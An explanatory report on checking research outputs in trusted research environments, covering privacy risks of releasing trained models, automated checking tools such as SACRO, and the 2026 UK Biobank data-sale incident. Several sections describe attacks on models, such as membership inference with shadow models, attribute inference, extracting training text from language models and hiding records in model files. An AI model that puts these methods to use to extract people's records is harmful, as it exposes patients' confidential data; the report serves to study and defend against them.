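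This argument is persuasive for a few dozen papers that report mostly regressions, but nobody has proved that varied results are safe. It is also weaker when authors publish their code, which shows an attacker exactly how they selected and cleaned the data. According to Jarosz and colleagues, Bureau leaders acknowledged in August that AI tools are creating new ways to re-identify people and making the risk harder to estimate.

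For a typical paper with about a hundred coefficients from a large sample, the accuracy lost to noise at these levels would probably outweigh the protection gained. The case for differential privacy is much stronger when researchers want to publish thousands of counts for small areas, because such output resembles the census tables from which Abowd and colleagues reconstructed individual records.

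## Can a trained machine-learning model be released?

A trained machine-learning model can sometimes leave a research environment safely, but a checker can't tell whether it is safe by reading it. A checker can read all eight coefficients of a simple regression, but the model that Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained on hospital records in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* has 49.5 million learned numbers. If an American research data centre counted each number as an estimate, its rule of 30 people per estimate would require records on about 1.5 billion people.

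Researchers usually want to take both the trained model and a report on its performance out of the research environment. The report goes through ordinary output checking. The model is harder to check, but a hospital that wants to use it on its own patients needs the model itself.

### What is in the file

A saved model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that the training software adjusts until the predictions fit the data. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues explain in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (2021) that the file may also hold the researcher's settings, the names of variables and a record of how far training had progressed. None of this looks like a patient's record, and a checker can't tell from the parameters whether they encode one.

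Some kinds of model store records from their training data. A k-nearest-neighbours model predicts whether a 58-year-old smoker will have a stroke by finding the most similar patients in its training data and counting how many of them had one. It can't work without those patients' records, so anyone who receives the model receives the records too. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups, such as people who did and didn't have a stroke, and keeps the training records that determine where the boundary lies. A researcher who doesn't know this could export patients' data by accident.

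A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. It doesn't copy their records, but if one of its final branches contains only one person, it has the same disclosure risk as a table cell with a count of one.

A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a model on purpose. A large file of unreadable numbers has far more room for hidden records than a table does.

### How an outsider could learn about patients from a model

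In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's details tries to find out whether that person was in the training data. This matters when being in the data is itself confidential, as it would be for the patients of an HIV clinic. The attack works because many models predict more confidently for records they were trained on than for new ones. The difference is largest when a model has overfitted, meaning it has memorised its examples instead of learning a general pattern.

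Suppose an HIV clinic releases a model that predicts kidney disease and gives a probability with each prediction. The model gives the right answer a probability of at least 95% for 90% of the patients in its training data, but for only 20% of other people. An attacker who knows that a colleague has kidney disease enters the colleague's age and blood results, and the model gives kidney disease a probability of 97%. If the attacker previously thought there was a 50% chance that the colleague was in the clinic's data, that chance rises to 82%. If the attacker started at 1%, it rises to only about 4%. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already suspects that the person is in the data.

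A real attacker wouldn't know the 90% and 20% figures, but could estimate them by training imitations of the model, known as shadow models, on similar data of their own and comparing the imitations' confidence on records inside and outside that data. Jefferson and colleagues report that this can work even when the shadow models differ from the original in design and training data.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to fill in a missing value. An early demonstration used a model that predicted drug doses to recover sensitive facts about patients in its training data. But a correct guess doesn't prove a leak. If a model has learned that smoking causes lung disease, anyone can use it to guess that a person with lung disease smoked, whether or not that person was in the data. The Census Bureau and its critics disagreed on this point when the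 guess was a resident's race, based on the make-up of the block.

Models that generate text may also reproduce passages from their training data. Researchers have recovered training examples from GPT-2, an early language model, and found that this could happen even without overfitting. If a facility trained such a model on doctors' letters, the model might reproduce part of a letter. All three attacks are harder for someone who can only query the model than for someone who has the model file, but they can still succeed.

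### What the facilities said, and what GRAIMATTER proposed

For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues contacted 73 operators of research environments in Britain and abroad, 22 of whom agreed to an interview. These operators had mature procedures for checking conventional statistics. Jefferson and colleagues report from the same survey that facilities across the board lacked mature processes and tools for checking trained models, and relied on some manual checking that was probably inadequate. The operators who declined may have been better or worse prepared.

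GRAIMATTER, a British project that ran from January to August 2022 according to the University of Dundee, aimed to guide facilities on exporting models. It examined technical tools and legal and ethical questions, and published its recommendations as Jefferson, Liley and colleagues (2022), *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*. The project also helped to fund the paper by Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, which suggests several measures. Facilities could restrict k-nearest-neighbours models and support vector machines, or control them more tightly. They could have experts inspect the researcher's code. They could also withhold perhaps 10% of the records from the researcher, so that staff can compare how the finished model behaves on records it was and wasn't trained on.

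The same paper raises the question of who is responsible if somebody extracts a patient's data years after release. If a model contains only anonymous information, data protection law doesn't apply. If it may contain personal data, the facility needs a contract that either passes the legal duties to the recipient or keeps them with the original data holder. Somebody has to decide before release which case applies, and the decision depends on the technical risk, which the checker can't see.

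### Attacking the model before release

SACRO-ML is free software that came out of GRAIMATTER and the later SACRO project. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of tools, one for use before training and one for after.

The first set of tools covers decision trees, random forests (large collections of trees whose predictions are combined), support vector machines and neural networks built with a common software library. It warns researchers when their settings fall outside limits chosen by the facility. For example, the usual default allows the last branch of a tree to be based on one person's data, but a facility could require at least ten people. The tools can also apply differential privacy to neural networks and support vector machines.

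The second set attacks the finished model. One test checks whether the model's confidence about a record is closer to that of models trained with the record or without it. Another makes the unrealistic assumption that the attacker knows who was in the training data, and trains a second model to distinguish those people from everyone else using the first model's predictions. Staff use this worst case because they can't know what attacks people will invent after release. The attacks need only the saved predictions, so they work on many kinds of models, including some written in other programming languages.

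To test for attribute inference, the software removes one value from a record, tries every possible replacement and checks which makes the model most confident. It guesses only if one value, or one unbroken range of values, stands out. A guess at a number, such as income, counts as correct if it is within 10%. The software then compares the share of patients it guesses correctly inside and outside the training data. If it is right for 12% of patients in the training data and 8% of others, the ratio is 1.5, and anything above 1 counts as a leak. The percentages matter as well as the ratio, since 0.3% and 0.2% would also give 1.5.

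Smith and colleagues warn against judging a model by its average risk. An attack could do no better than guessing for 9,990 patients and still identify the other ten with certainty. Their paper describes the software but gives no results from real research models, so it doesn't show how many dangerous models the tests would catch or how many harmless ones they would block. Running the tests also takes expertise. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, written for facility managers, calls checking models "very much a specialist activity".

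### How much did a hospital model memorise?

Stibbe and colleagues built a model that works like a language model, but its "words" are coded diagnoses, drugs and test results. They trained it on the histories of 228,508 hospital patients and looked for signs that it had retained details about particular people.

They gave the model up to 400 codes from a patient's history and had it predict the next 100. It did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for patients in the training data than for others. They also gave it the opening of a history, just long enough to match only one patient in the training data, and counted how often it went on to produce a diagnosis of depression that the patient really had.

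In their last and most direct test, they trained a second version of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every history. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict a random label, so a model that predicts the labels better than chance must have memorised something. To make sure the test could detect memorisation, they also deliberately overfitted a model on 1,000 patients.

| Test | Patients in the training data | Other patients |
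|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced the depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Score for recovering the random label (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| The same score for the overfitted model | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The full-scale model had memorised a little, but not enough for these attacks to expose patients reliably. The depression test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts were short and the diagnosis often came much later in the patient's history. The result from the overfitted model is more worrying for research facilities, because a study of a rare disease may have no more than 1,000 patients. However, a careful researcher would stop training much sooner.

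Facilities can run similar tests on other health-record models using the free toolkit from *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025). The toolkit tests a model without needing access to its internals, with a particular focus on vulnerable groups of patients.

### Release, add noise, keep it inside or refuse

A facility that releases a model after attack tests gets the most use out of it, but can't recall the file once other people have copied it, even by closing a researcher's account. The tests also take staff time and computing power, especially if they involve training many imitations of a large model.

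The facility can reduce the risk by limiting who receives the model. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a plan to share models trained on Taiwan's national insurance records only with researchers who separately obtain access to the same records. Those researchers would gain little from attacking the models, since they can already see the data. The restriction also prevents hospitals without that access from using the models.

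Training with differential privacy limits how much any one person can change the model, usually by capping each person's influence at every step and adding noise. The cap has to cover a patient's whole history, because protecting one diagnosis at a time would leave the combination of diagnoses exposed. This makes the model less accurate, and Smith and colleagues don't estimate by how much. The loss is probably greatest for rare conditions, which the model has to learn from a few people. A facility can preserve accuracy by accepting a larger ε, but this soon weakens the guarantee. When ε is 8, an intruder who starts with a 50% suspicion that someone is in the data can become up to 99.97% certain.

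The facility can instead keep the model inside and let outsiders send queries. It can log every query, limit their number and stop the service if something goes wrong. But it has to run the service for as long as anyone depends on it, and every answer is an output that may leak confidential information. Users may also be able to copy a simple model. A logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum, has 11 unknown numbers if it uses ten characteristics (ten weights and a constant). Exact answers about 11 suitably chosen patients give 11 equations, which users can solve to find those numbers.

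Refusing to release a model does the facility almost no harm, but it prevents other researchers from reproducing the work and patients elsewhere from benefiting from it. Refusal is clearly right for a k-nearest-neighbours model of patients' records. It would be excessive for a small decision tree, because a checker can count the people in each final branch as if it were a cell in a table. A large model trained on a whole country's medical records should stay inside the facility until there is better evidence about what such models retain.

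### Foresight stayed inside and still ran into trouble

The Foresight project in England took that cautious approach. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model inside NHS England's research environment to predict patients' future health from their past records. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions and prescriptions, between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing but couldn't see the data or the model. According to the team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), the model's predictions also had to stay inside the environment.

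The project launched publicly in May 2025. NHS England had paused it by early June, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported. Doctors' leaders said they hadn't known that GP records collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train the model. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, they asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. They objected to the project's purpose, and no one had reported a leak. Keeping a model inside the research environment protects against disclosure but doesn't settle whether it should have been trained.

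The researchers published a preprint in August 2026, which medConfidential, a campaign group hostile to the project, quotes in *The Adolescent Health Study*. According to the quoted preprint, the team had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had measured their predictions of COVID-19 outcomes. The team hadn't asked to export even those summary results before the pause. medConfidential fairly objects that NHS England was already saying the model "demonstrates significant potential benefits" when nobody outside could check. It also reports that the Commissioner treated NHS England, not the research body that had arranged access, as legally responsible for the data. The project was still on hold when the group wrote.

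medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test trained models inside the trusted research environment and release what they learn instead of the model. Its example is the RECOVERY trial's finding that dexamethasone, a steroid, helped certain groups of COVID-19 patients. A checker can read a finding like that, and other doctors can challenge it. Releasing only the findings would work well for a model that helps researchers discover which treatment suits which patients, but not for one meant to predict an individual patient's risk during an appointment, because the doctor would need the model's answer for that patient.

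## How much of the checking can software do?

Software can run the numerical tests that make up much of an output checker's work, such as checking that every cell in a table represents at least ten people. It still can't reliably determine whether two tables that are harmless separately would expose someone when combined, or whether a researcher has a good reason for an exception. Most facilities that use it therefore treat its results as advice to a human checker. A few rely on the software alone, which works only because they limit what researchers can request.

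### Why facilities want help

At the ONS's Secure Research Service, two people independently check every output by hand, according to *SOAR* by DARE UK, a programme that funds better infrastructure for research on sensitive data. Checking one output should take a few minutes, but requests pile up. In *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, Smith, Albashir and colleagues reported in 2023 that checking could take more than ten days at some of the busier British facilities, and usually longer for machine-learning models.

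*Output checking* (Bär, Kuin and Verkooijen, 2026) explains that the risk of errors had also grown at Statistics Netherlands, because staff did most of the work by hand while the datasets became more numerous and complex. The office now uses an application that tests files as researchers submit them, for example by looking for numbers below 10. Such a scan can find a count of 7, but it can't determine how many people an average of €31,000 is based on unless the researcher supplies the counts.

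The sorting of outputs into runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens gives an idea of how much work a machine could take over. The categories come from factory management, where engineers used them to separate predictable orders from unusual ones. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, give rough shares for research outputs, though they don't explain how they arrived at them:

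| Type | Share of outputs | Example | Does it suit a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runners | 80–90% | A small table with large counts, or a regression coefficient | Yes |
| Repeaters | 10–20% | A graph, or a table with a count below the threshold | Partly: software can flag it, but a person has to judge it |
| Strangers | 1–2% | A statistic the facility has never seen before | No |
| Aliens | Not given | Individual records, quotations or video | No: managers have to decide whether the facility should release such things at all |

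A type of output should be a stranger only once, because the expert who deals with the first one also decides how to treat later ones. After seeing a first heat map, for example, the expert might class all heat maps as runners.

When Alves and Ritchie wrote, staff still checked runners by hand because it was faster than using the available programs. One of these, tau-Argus, can't test a table until somebody has written a description of it. Writing one is worthwhile for a statistical office that publishes the same table every year, but not for a researcher who tries six versions of a table in an afternoon.

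### How SACRO checks a table

SACRO avoids the extra description by testing each result as the researcher produces it. It is free software with two parts. Researchers use ACRO, which works with Python, R and Stata, and checkers use a separate viewer. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, by Preen, Albashir and colleagues, explains how the parts fit together.

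The facility first puts its limits in a settings file. By default, a cell needs at least ten records, its two largest contributors may not make up more than 90% of the total, and the p in the p% test is 10. ACRO shows these limits to researchers at the start of each session.

The researcher then writes the usual command with a short prefix, so that "pandas.crosstab" in Python becomes "acro.crosstab". ACRO produces the requested table and uses the same records to count each cell's contributors and work out how much the largest ones account for. It compares the results with the facility's limits and shows the researcher the table alongside a second one that lists the tests each cell failed. If the researcher or the facility has switched on automatic suppression, ACRO also blanks the failing cells.

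Preen and colleagues demonstrate this with average income from grants, by year and type of grant. These are the first three years, with the reasons for suppression added:

| Year | Type G | Type N | Type R | Type R/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9,921,906 | Blank (p% test) | 8,402,284 | Blank (too few records, and both dominance tests) |
| 2011 | 8,502,246 | 124,014 | 7,716,880 | Blank (too few records) |
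| 2012 | 11,458,580 | 131,859 | 6,958,051 | Blank (too few records) |

The last column fails in every year, so the researcher would probably do better to merge it with another type than to publish a column of blanks. The researcher can also remove the table from the request, or ask for an exception and type a reason. In the demonstration the reason is "Trust me, I'm a professor!", which ACRO accepts and records, but a person has to decide whether it is good enough.

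When the researcher finishes, ACRO saves the results with a report on every test. The checker opens them in the viewer, which highlights the failing cells in red and shows the researcher's comments and code. The checker approves or rejects each output, and the viewer packages only the approved ones for release.

For a regression, ACRO applies the usual British test, which requires at least ten more records than coefficients. The demonstration has 811 records and four coefficients, so it passes. But version 0.4.7, which Preen and colleagues describe, doesn't check how many people are in each category. It would therefore pass the regression that reveals the only surgeon's pay, as long as the data covered at least 12 staff.

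Preen and colleagues say a "pass" means only that an output has met a minimum set of tests that staff would otherwise have had to do by hand; it doesn't certify the output as safe.

### What the trials found

Five British facilities took part in the original project in 2023: OpenSAFELY and four Scottish "safe havens", which hold health and other public records. The most useful trial was at one of the havens, the Grampian Data Safe Haven. Its staff ran SACRO on real outputs from past projects and compared its results with those of human checkers. They found it as accurate as a human checker and planned to make it a full part of their process. They also wanted it to cover more of the statistical methods available in R.

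That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the published account doesn't give the number of outputs, how many disclosive ones the software missed or how many harmless ones it flagged. Overall agreement can mislead when refusals are rare. If staff refuse 5% of outputs, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time. A better trial would report the two kinds of error separately.

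Installing the software took more work than the demonstrations suggest. Grampian didn't allow Python in its main environment, so its staff had to test SACRO in a separate one. Green, a member of the SACRO team, describes later trials in which the software failed because users had old versions of their statistical packages. It also couldn't interpret a common Stata command that creates new variables and runs a regression in one step, so the team had users do the two steps separately.

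In early 2025, ONS began a larger trial, SOAR, intended to compare the tool with manual checking. It soon had the Python version and the viewer working inside the Secure Research Service, found compatibility problems with the Stata and R versions, and recruited three outside organisations as testers, according to DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer*. DARE UK announced the final reports of SOAR and five other projects in July 2026. It summarised their common finding as being that the barriers to wider use lie in governance, policy and coordination as well as technology. Only some of the six projects concerned output checking, so the summary provides little evidence of how many disclosures the tool catches.

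The UK Data Service is running a similar trial for SecureLab, with £313,441 of funding compared with £46,760 for SOAR. The project will also test the tool against the accreditation rules under the Digital Economy Act, according to DARE UK's *SOCRATES*. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* lists October 2026 as the planned end date.

In 2023 Smith and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that most British research environments would have SACRO by the end of 2025. Preen and colleagues list Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales among the organisations deploying it. But ONS and the UK Data Service, which run two of the country's main facilities for social science, were still trialling it in 2025, so the forecast was probably too optimistic.

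### When the computer decides alone

Norway's microdata.no, which Statistics Norway developed with the country's research data centre, has no human checkers. Researchers write commands in the system's own language and get results immediately, without seeing any individual records. The system produces only the kinds of output its rules cover. In Alves and Ritchie's terms, those outputs are runners and all others are aliens. The operators study the aliens to decide which rules to add.

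The automatic rules in microdata.no have to be strict because no person checks the results. Tables at first had to cover at least 1,000 observations. The system adds noise to every count, trims extreme values and replaces the individual dots in a scatter plot with coarse blocks, according to a microdata.no presentation (2023). *Output SDC Measures and User Behaviour Detection in microdata.no* (Klungre, 2025) adds that the system suppresses small groups and reduces the precision of results. It also scans researchers' scripts for patterns that suggest misuse, since someone could still combine the results of several commands to learn about a person.

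In return, researchers at authorised institutions can start work quickly, without waiting for staff to approve each project and extract its data. This works well for a study of how earnings vary by age across Norway. It would be of little use for studying a disease with 400 patients if the 1,000-observation limit still applied, and there is no checker to make an exception.

LISSY, a system for analysing international data on income and wealth, can have slightly less strict rules than Norway's system because a person can review doubtful cases. Researchers send in code, and the computer accepts it, rejects it or sets it aside for review. LISSY handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff. ONS's laboratory received about 2,500 requests a year at its busiest, but a LISSY job may be a test run that the researcher never publishes.

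Fully automated systems don't always have stricter rules. DataSHIELD, a set of tools for analysing data held at several sites, also uses a restricted list of commands instead of human checkers. Preen and colleagues point out that it allows maximum and minimum values and doesn't suppress cells with a count of zero, both of which British checkers would normally question.

### The argument over replacing people

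In October 2023 the SACRO project published its *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk*. ONS, OpenSAFELY, Public Health Scotland and ICPSR, an American archive of social science data, were among the organisations that adopted it. They support wider use of software in checking, provided that facilities test it thoroughly on varied data, train their staff and monitor the error rates of people and machines. Each facility can still choose how much risk to accept.

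In the statement's process, software first grades each output green, amber or red. For example, a table in which only one Asian man has had a heart attack would be red, and the researcher might then merge some ethnic groups. At least one person still checks every output, including the green ones, but a facility that now uses two checkers could drop to one.

Supporters expect automated checking to free skilled staff for difficult cases and to reduce the mistakes people make when they get tired of counting. Members of the public whom the project consulted also saw these benefits. But the consultations raised the worry that checkers might stop concentrating once they saw a green report, and earlier research had found wider public concern about relying too much on automated decisions.

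The worry seems justified. The project describes its software as an "extra pair of eyes", but in a facility that drops its second checker, the software would replace a person. A second person working independently can notice problems the first did not, which may be lost if the remaining checker trusts a green grade and notices nothing that the software missed. Facilities could measure this by planting outputs with known problems and seeing whether checkers miss more of them after a green grade.

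Alves and Ritchie go further than the consensus statement. In their model, a facility could release runners automatically and have staff check everything else. This would save far more time, because runners make up most of the work. Automatic release would be reasonable for a regression on a large sample if staff also rechecked a random selection. Tables and averages are riskier, because even those with large counts can expose someone through differencing.

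### Systems that learn from past decisions

SACRO's tests are fixed rules that anyone can read. CASD, the French secure data centre, has instead trained a model on its experts' past decisions to accept or refuse files. The model warns human checkers about files that may break the rules. *An Efficient Semi-automated Data Export Checking System to Avoid Confidential Data Leakage* explains that the first version, introduced in 2023, could judge only a whole batch of files, while the 2025 version judges each file separately. *From COACH to COACH+* (2025) describes a similar system with a neural network that examines plots.

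A model trained on checkers' past decisions can pick up patterns for which nobody has written a rule, but it also learns the checkers' mistakes. If they have usually accepted regressions that were really tables of averages, the model will learn to accept them too. Testing it against more of the same checkers' decisions wouldn't reveal the problem.

CASD has also added language models. *Enhancing Statistical Disclosure Control using Large Language Models* (Rigaud, 2025) explains that they identify which columns of a table contain headcounts, so that the system can check them against the minimum. They also determine whether a file contains code, data or ordinary text, and whether a person could read it. The language models only supply information to the model that rates the risk, and experts review the files that model flags.

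As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published error rates for a language model working as an output checker. Related work addresses different tasks. The *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tests how well language models keep to limits on the detail they disclose, not how well they spot disclosures in somebody else's table. sdcMicro's *AI-assisted anonymization* uses a language model to suggest how to protect a dataset before researchers see it. It sends the model only descriptions of the variables, such as their names and categories, not the records. An output checker would need the results themselves, so a facility would have to run the model inside its own secure environment.

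### What the software can't see

The most serious gap is differencing, because ACRO tests each result as the researcher produces it and doesn't compare it with earlier ones. In the second table of its own demonstration, which gives total grant income, ACRO removes the small cells before adding up each year, so that readers can't recover them from the totals. The total for 2011 is about 667.2 million without the R/G grants. If the researcher also requested total grant income by year, without splitting it by type, that table would pass because each total covers many records. Its figure for 2011 would include the R/G grants, so subtracting 667.2 million from it would reveal the R/G total that ACRO had hidden.

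The developers are working on ways to flag such risks within a session and to build a library of past outputs. Risks from other projects' releases are harder to flag, because the software would need details of exactly which records and definitions each project used. Smith and colleagues called automatic checking for differencing a "holy grail" and said no facility had a satisfactory solution. Even a complete library at one facility would not include papers based on the same data at another.

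Software can also miss what a single number reveals. In an invented table from Alves and Ritchie, 90% of 20 men with diabetes have no genetic marker. The percentage is based on 20 people, so it would pass a threshold of ten, but it shows that exactly two of the men have the marker. Software can flag safe results too. ACRO, for example, treats every zero as disclosive by default, so a person has to pick out the harmless ones.

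A count of records doesn't show whether they are independent. A dishonest researcher could reach a count of twelve by including each of three people's rows four times.

The viewer displays notes, programs and other files that ACRO doesn't support, but runs no tests on them. A language model might catch an obvious problem, such as a comment in the code that names a firm. It would have more trouble with a sentence such as "the results are similar to those in our earlier paper", because it would also need the earlier paper's results.

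## What went wrong at UK Biobank in 2026, and what does it say about the Five Safes?

In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese online marketplace offered the health records of volunteers in UK Biobank, a British medical study of half a million people. UK Biobank had said its access procedures were aligned with the Five Safes, but researchers could take files off its platform without anyone checking them first. The case supports critics who say that an organisation can answer all five questions and still protect its data poorly. Output checking would have stopped only some of what went wrong.

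### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health, gave biological samples and agreed to let researchers follow their medical records. From 2012, approved researchers around the world could download the data, with names removed, to analyse on their own computers. Each researcher's institution signed a contract promising to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them when the project ended. More than 4,000 projects had received downloads by mid-2024, according to a report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026).

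In 2021 UK Biobank opened a remote system, the Research Analysis Platform, to all approved researchers. It built the platform mainly for whole genome sequences, which were too large to send out. Researchers could still download most other data. In 2024 UK Biobank made the platform the normal way to access all its data and, with a few exceptions, blocked downloads of the files it supplied.

The block had a large gap because researchers still needed to export their results, and the platform couldn't distinguish a results file from a table of participants that somebody had modified and saved as a new file. The rules forbade exporting such a table, and researchers had to take training on the rules. The company that ran the platform also looked for suspicious downloads, but only after they had happened.

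### Records posted by accident

The first problems reported in 2026 involved data that researchers had posted online by mistake. Journals often require authors to publish their code, and some researchers had uploaded participants' data along with it to GitHub, a website for sharing code. On 14 March the Guardian reported that this had happened dozens of times. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). Rocher and Morley, citing the Guardian's investigation in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, write that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices to have data taken down.

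The Guardian also tested whether it could find a particular person in the data. A volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter used these to find her hospital diagnoses. UK Biobank's chief executive replied in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026) that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality", because the volunteer had supplied the information herself.

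That reply is unconvincing, because a friend, relative or employer could easily know both facts. Participants were aged 40 to 69 when they joined, so their dates of birth cover roughly 400 months. A file on 400,000 people would contain about 1,000 born in each month, and very few of those would have had the same major operation at about the same time.

The test involved one willing volunteer, so it doesn't show how many participants somebody could find this way. Collins also told participants that UK Biobank had no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. But UK Biobank might not know if this had happened, because somebody who looked up a neighbour in a leaked file would have no reason to report it.

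UK Biobank first found participants' data on a code-sharing site in 2022. By the time of the Guardian's report, UK Biobank had introduced compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication and daily automated searches. Those searches didn't detect the next problem, which appeared on a different kind of website.

### Records offered for sale

On 14 April an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, a peer-to-peer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Over the next three days, staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

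Staff approached the first seller as a possible buyer and received screenshots. The seller was advertising records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. By comparing samples and screenshots with its own systems, UK Biobank traced the data in the three listings to approved projects:

| Listing | Where the data had been supplied | Explanation from the institution |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project used a colleague's login, exported data and offered them for sale |
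| Second | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital (a screenshot) and Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital (a dataset) | None that accounted for both by June |
| Third | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who wasn't registered on the project used a registered researcher's account and exported data |

UK Biobank told the government about the listings on 20 April, and Alibaba removed them. On the morning of 23 April, UK Biobank closed the whole platform at the government's request, which also ended any analyses still running, although a minister told the House of Commons that day that it would suspend downloads until it had a new system to control them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026).

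The committee's account has several weaknesses, most of which the committee acknowledges. It relied heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers said, and could verify little of it. It didn't know who stood to benefit from the sales. It also believed that nobody had bought any data, which is hard to prove because Xianyu carries only the advertisements and sellers deliver the files by other means. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of participants' data connected with the third listing, so at least one seller apparently had data to deliver.

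It is also uncertain how all the data left UK Biobank. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases somebody modified the data and exported them from the platform. But it couldn't explain the second listing, and the project at Second Xiangya Hospital also held data it had downloaded in earlier years. UK Biobank had begun to examine the platform's logs back to mid-2024, although these may be incomplete.

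The committee was not fully independent either. All five members already sat on UK Biobank's committees, one as chair of the committee that oversees access, and the charity's general counsel served as secretary. The committee did appoint an outside risk expert, who concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email.

### What an output check would have stopped

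UK Biobank's committee wrote that once a check on outputs is in place, "the occurrence of the Incident should no longer be possible". That is probably right for the first and third listings if the hospitals' explanations are true, because no competent checker would release a table with one row for each of thousands of participants. Software could also catch a careless thief by searching outgoing files for the coded identifiers that UK Biobank gives participants.

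A more careful thief could remove the identifiers, photograph the screen, or hide records inside a trained model. The committee warned that someone might be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. The *Nature* article *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) says a remote platform "cannot fully prevent misuse of data by authorized users" and calls for an international agreement on real-time auditing and sanctions, including loss of access.

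The other failures would have needed different remedies:

| What went wrong | Would an output check have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Unregistered people used registered researchers' accounts | No. They could still have read the records on the screen |
| Researchers uploaded data from old downloads to code-sharing sites | No. Those data had already left |
| Institutions didn't confirm that they had deleted old downloads | No |
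| UK Biobank's monitoring missed the listings | No |
| Participants learned about the sales from the news | No |

Old downloads are the largest remaining problem. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had failed to confirm deletion. Around 200 had exemptions to keep working with downloaded data. In April 2026 roughly 1,200 projects with downloads were still running, and the last are due to end in April 2027. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that no audit can recover data already leaked online. He said such leaks had happened hundreds of times in the past year.

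For new projects, an output check should also prevent most accidental uploads. A researcher who works only on the platform has no local participant file to publish by mistake, and any code they export would have to pass the check.

Rocher recommended going further and adopting the OpenSAFELY approach, in which researchers send code to the records and never open them. A borrowed login would then be much less useful, because the borrower couldn't read or photograph individual records. But this approach wouldn't suit some of UK Biobank's users. Louise Thomas, who studies body scans at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that researchers who develop new ways of analysing images have to work with the images directly. She said their models can take months to run and that this work isn't feasible even on the present platform.

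### Why there was no check

UK Biobank already knew that it needed to check outputs. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until it could. Yet it continued to let researchers export unchecked files from a platform that held hospital diagnoses, which can be as sensitive as GP records.

UK Biobank cited the scale of the task, estimating that checking outputs by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff. It planned an automated system instead, spent March 2025 to February 2026 preparing the specification, and then invited bids. When the platform closed in April 2026, UK Biobank had to email more than 28,000 researchers, more than four times as many as the UK Statistics Authority had accredited under the Digital Economy Act.

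The cost doesn't justify having no check at all. UK Biobank could have checked files above a certain size, or a random sample, while it waited for the automated system. Staff at Our Future Health, another large British study, review each request by hand before anything leaves and allow only certain types of result, according to the study's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*.

### A closure of more than six months

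UK Biobank's board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations on 1 June. The most important for researchers are to stop participants' data leaving the platform and to remove old downloads, with audits of whether institutions have deleted them. The charity will also review how it grants access, set up its own security team and have outsiders examine its systems. It plans to commission research on re-identification that takes new AI models into account. The other three recommendations are to tell the board about incidents within 24 hours, contact all participants on the same day and decide how much risk to accept.

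On 2 July, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance for government-funded holders of this data. It covers how to decide who gets access, the security requirements, and what to consider when applicants are abroad. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), it expects holders to use secure data environments and protective measures based on the Five Safes. The government was responding to a failure at UK Biobank, which already claimed to follow the Five Safes, so asking for them again will help only if somebody examines how each holder applies them.

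Reopening has taken much longer than UK Biobank first expected. In April it told researchers that the platform would probably return in early May, but it later moved the date to September. Under the plan Collins (2026) describes in *UKB-RAP*, researchers would at first be able to work on the platform but not download results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. The committee's more detailed timetable had the automated system finished between April and June 2027, so "early 2027" may be optimistic.

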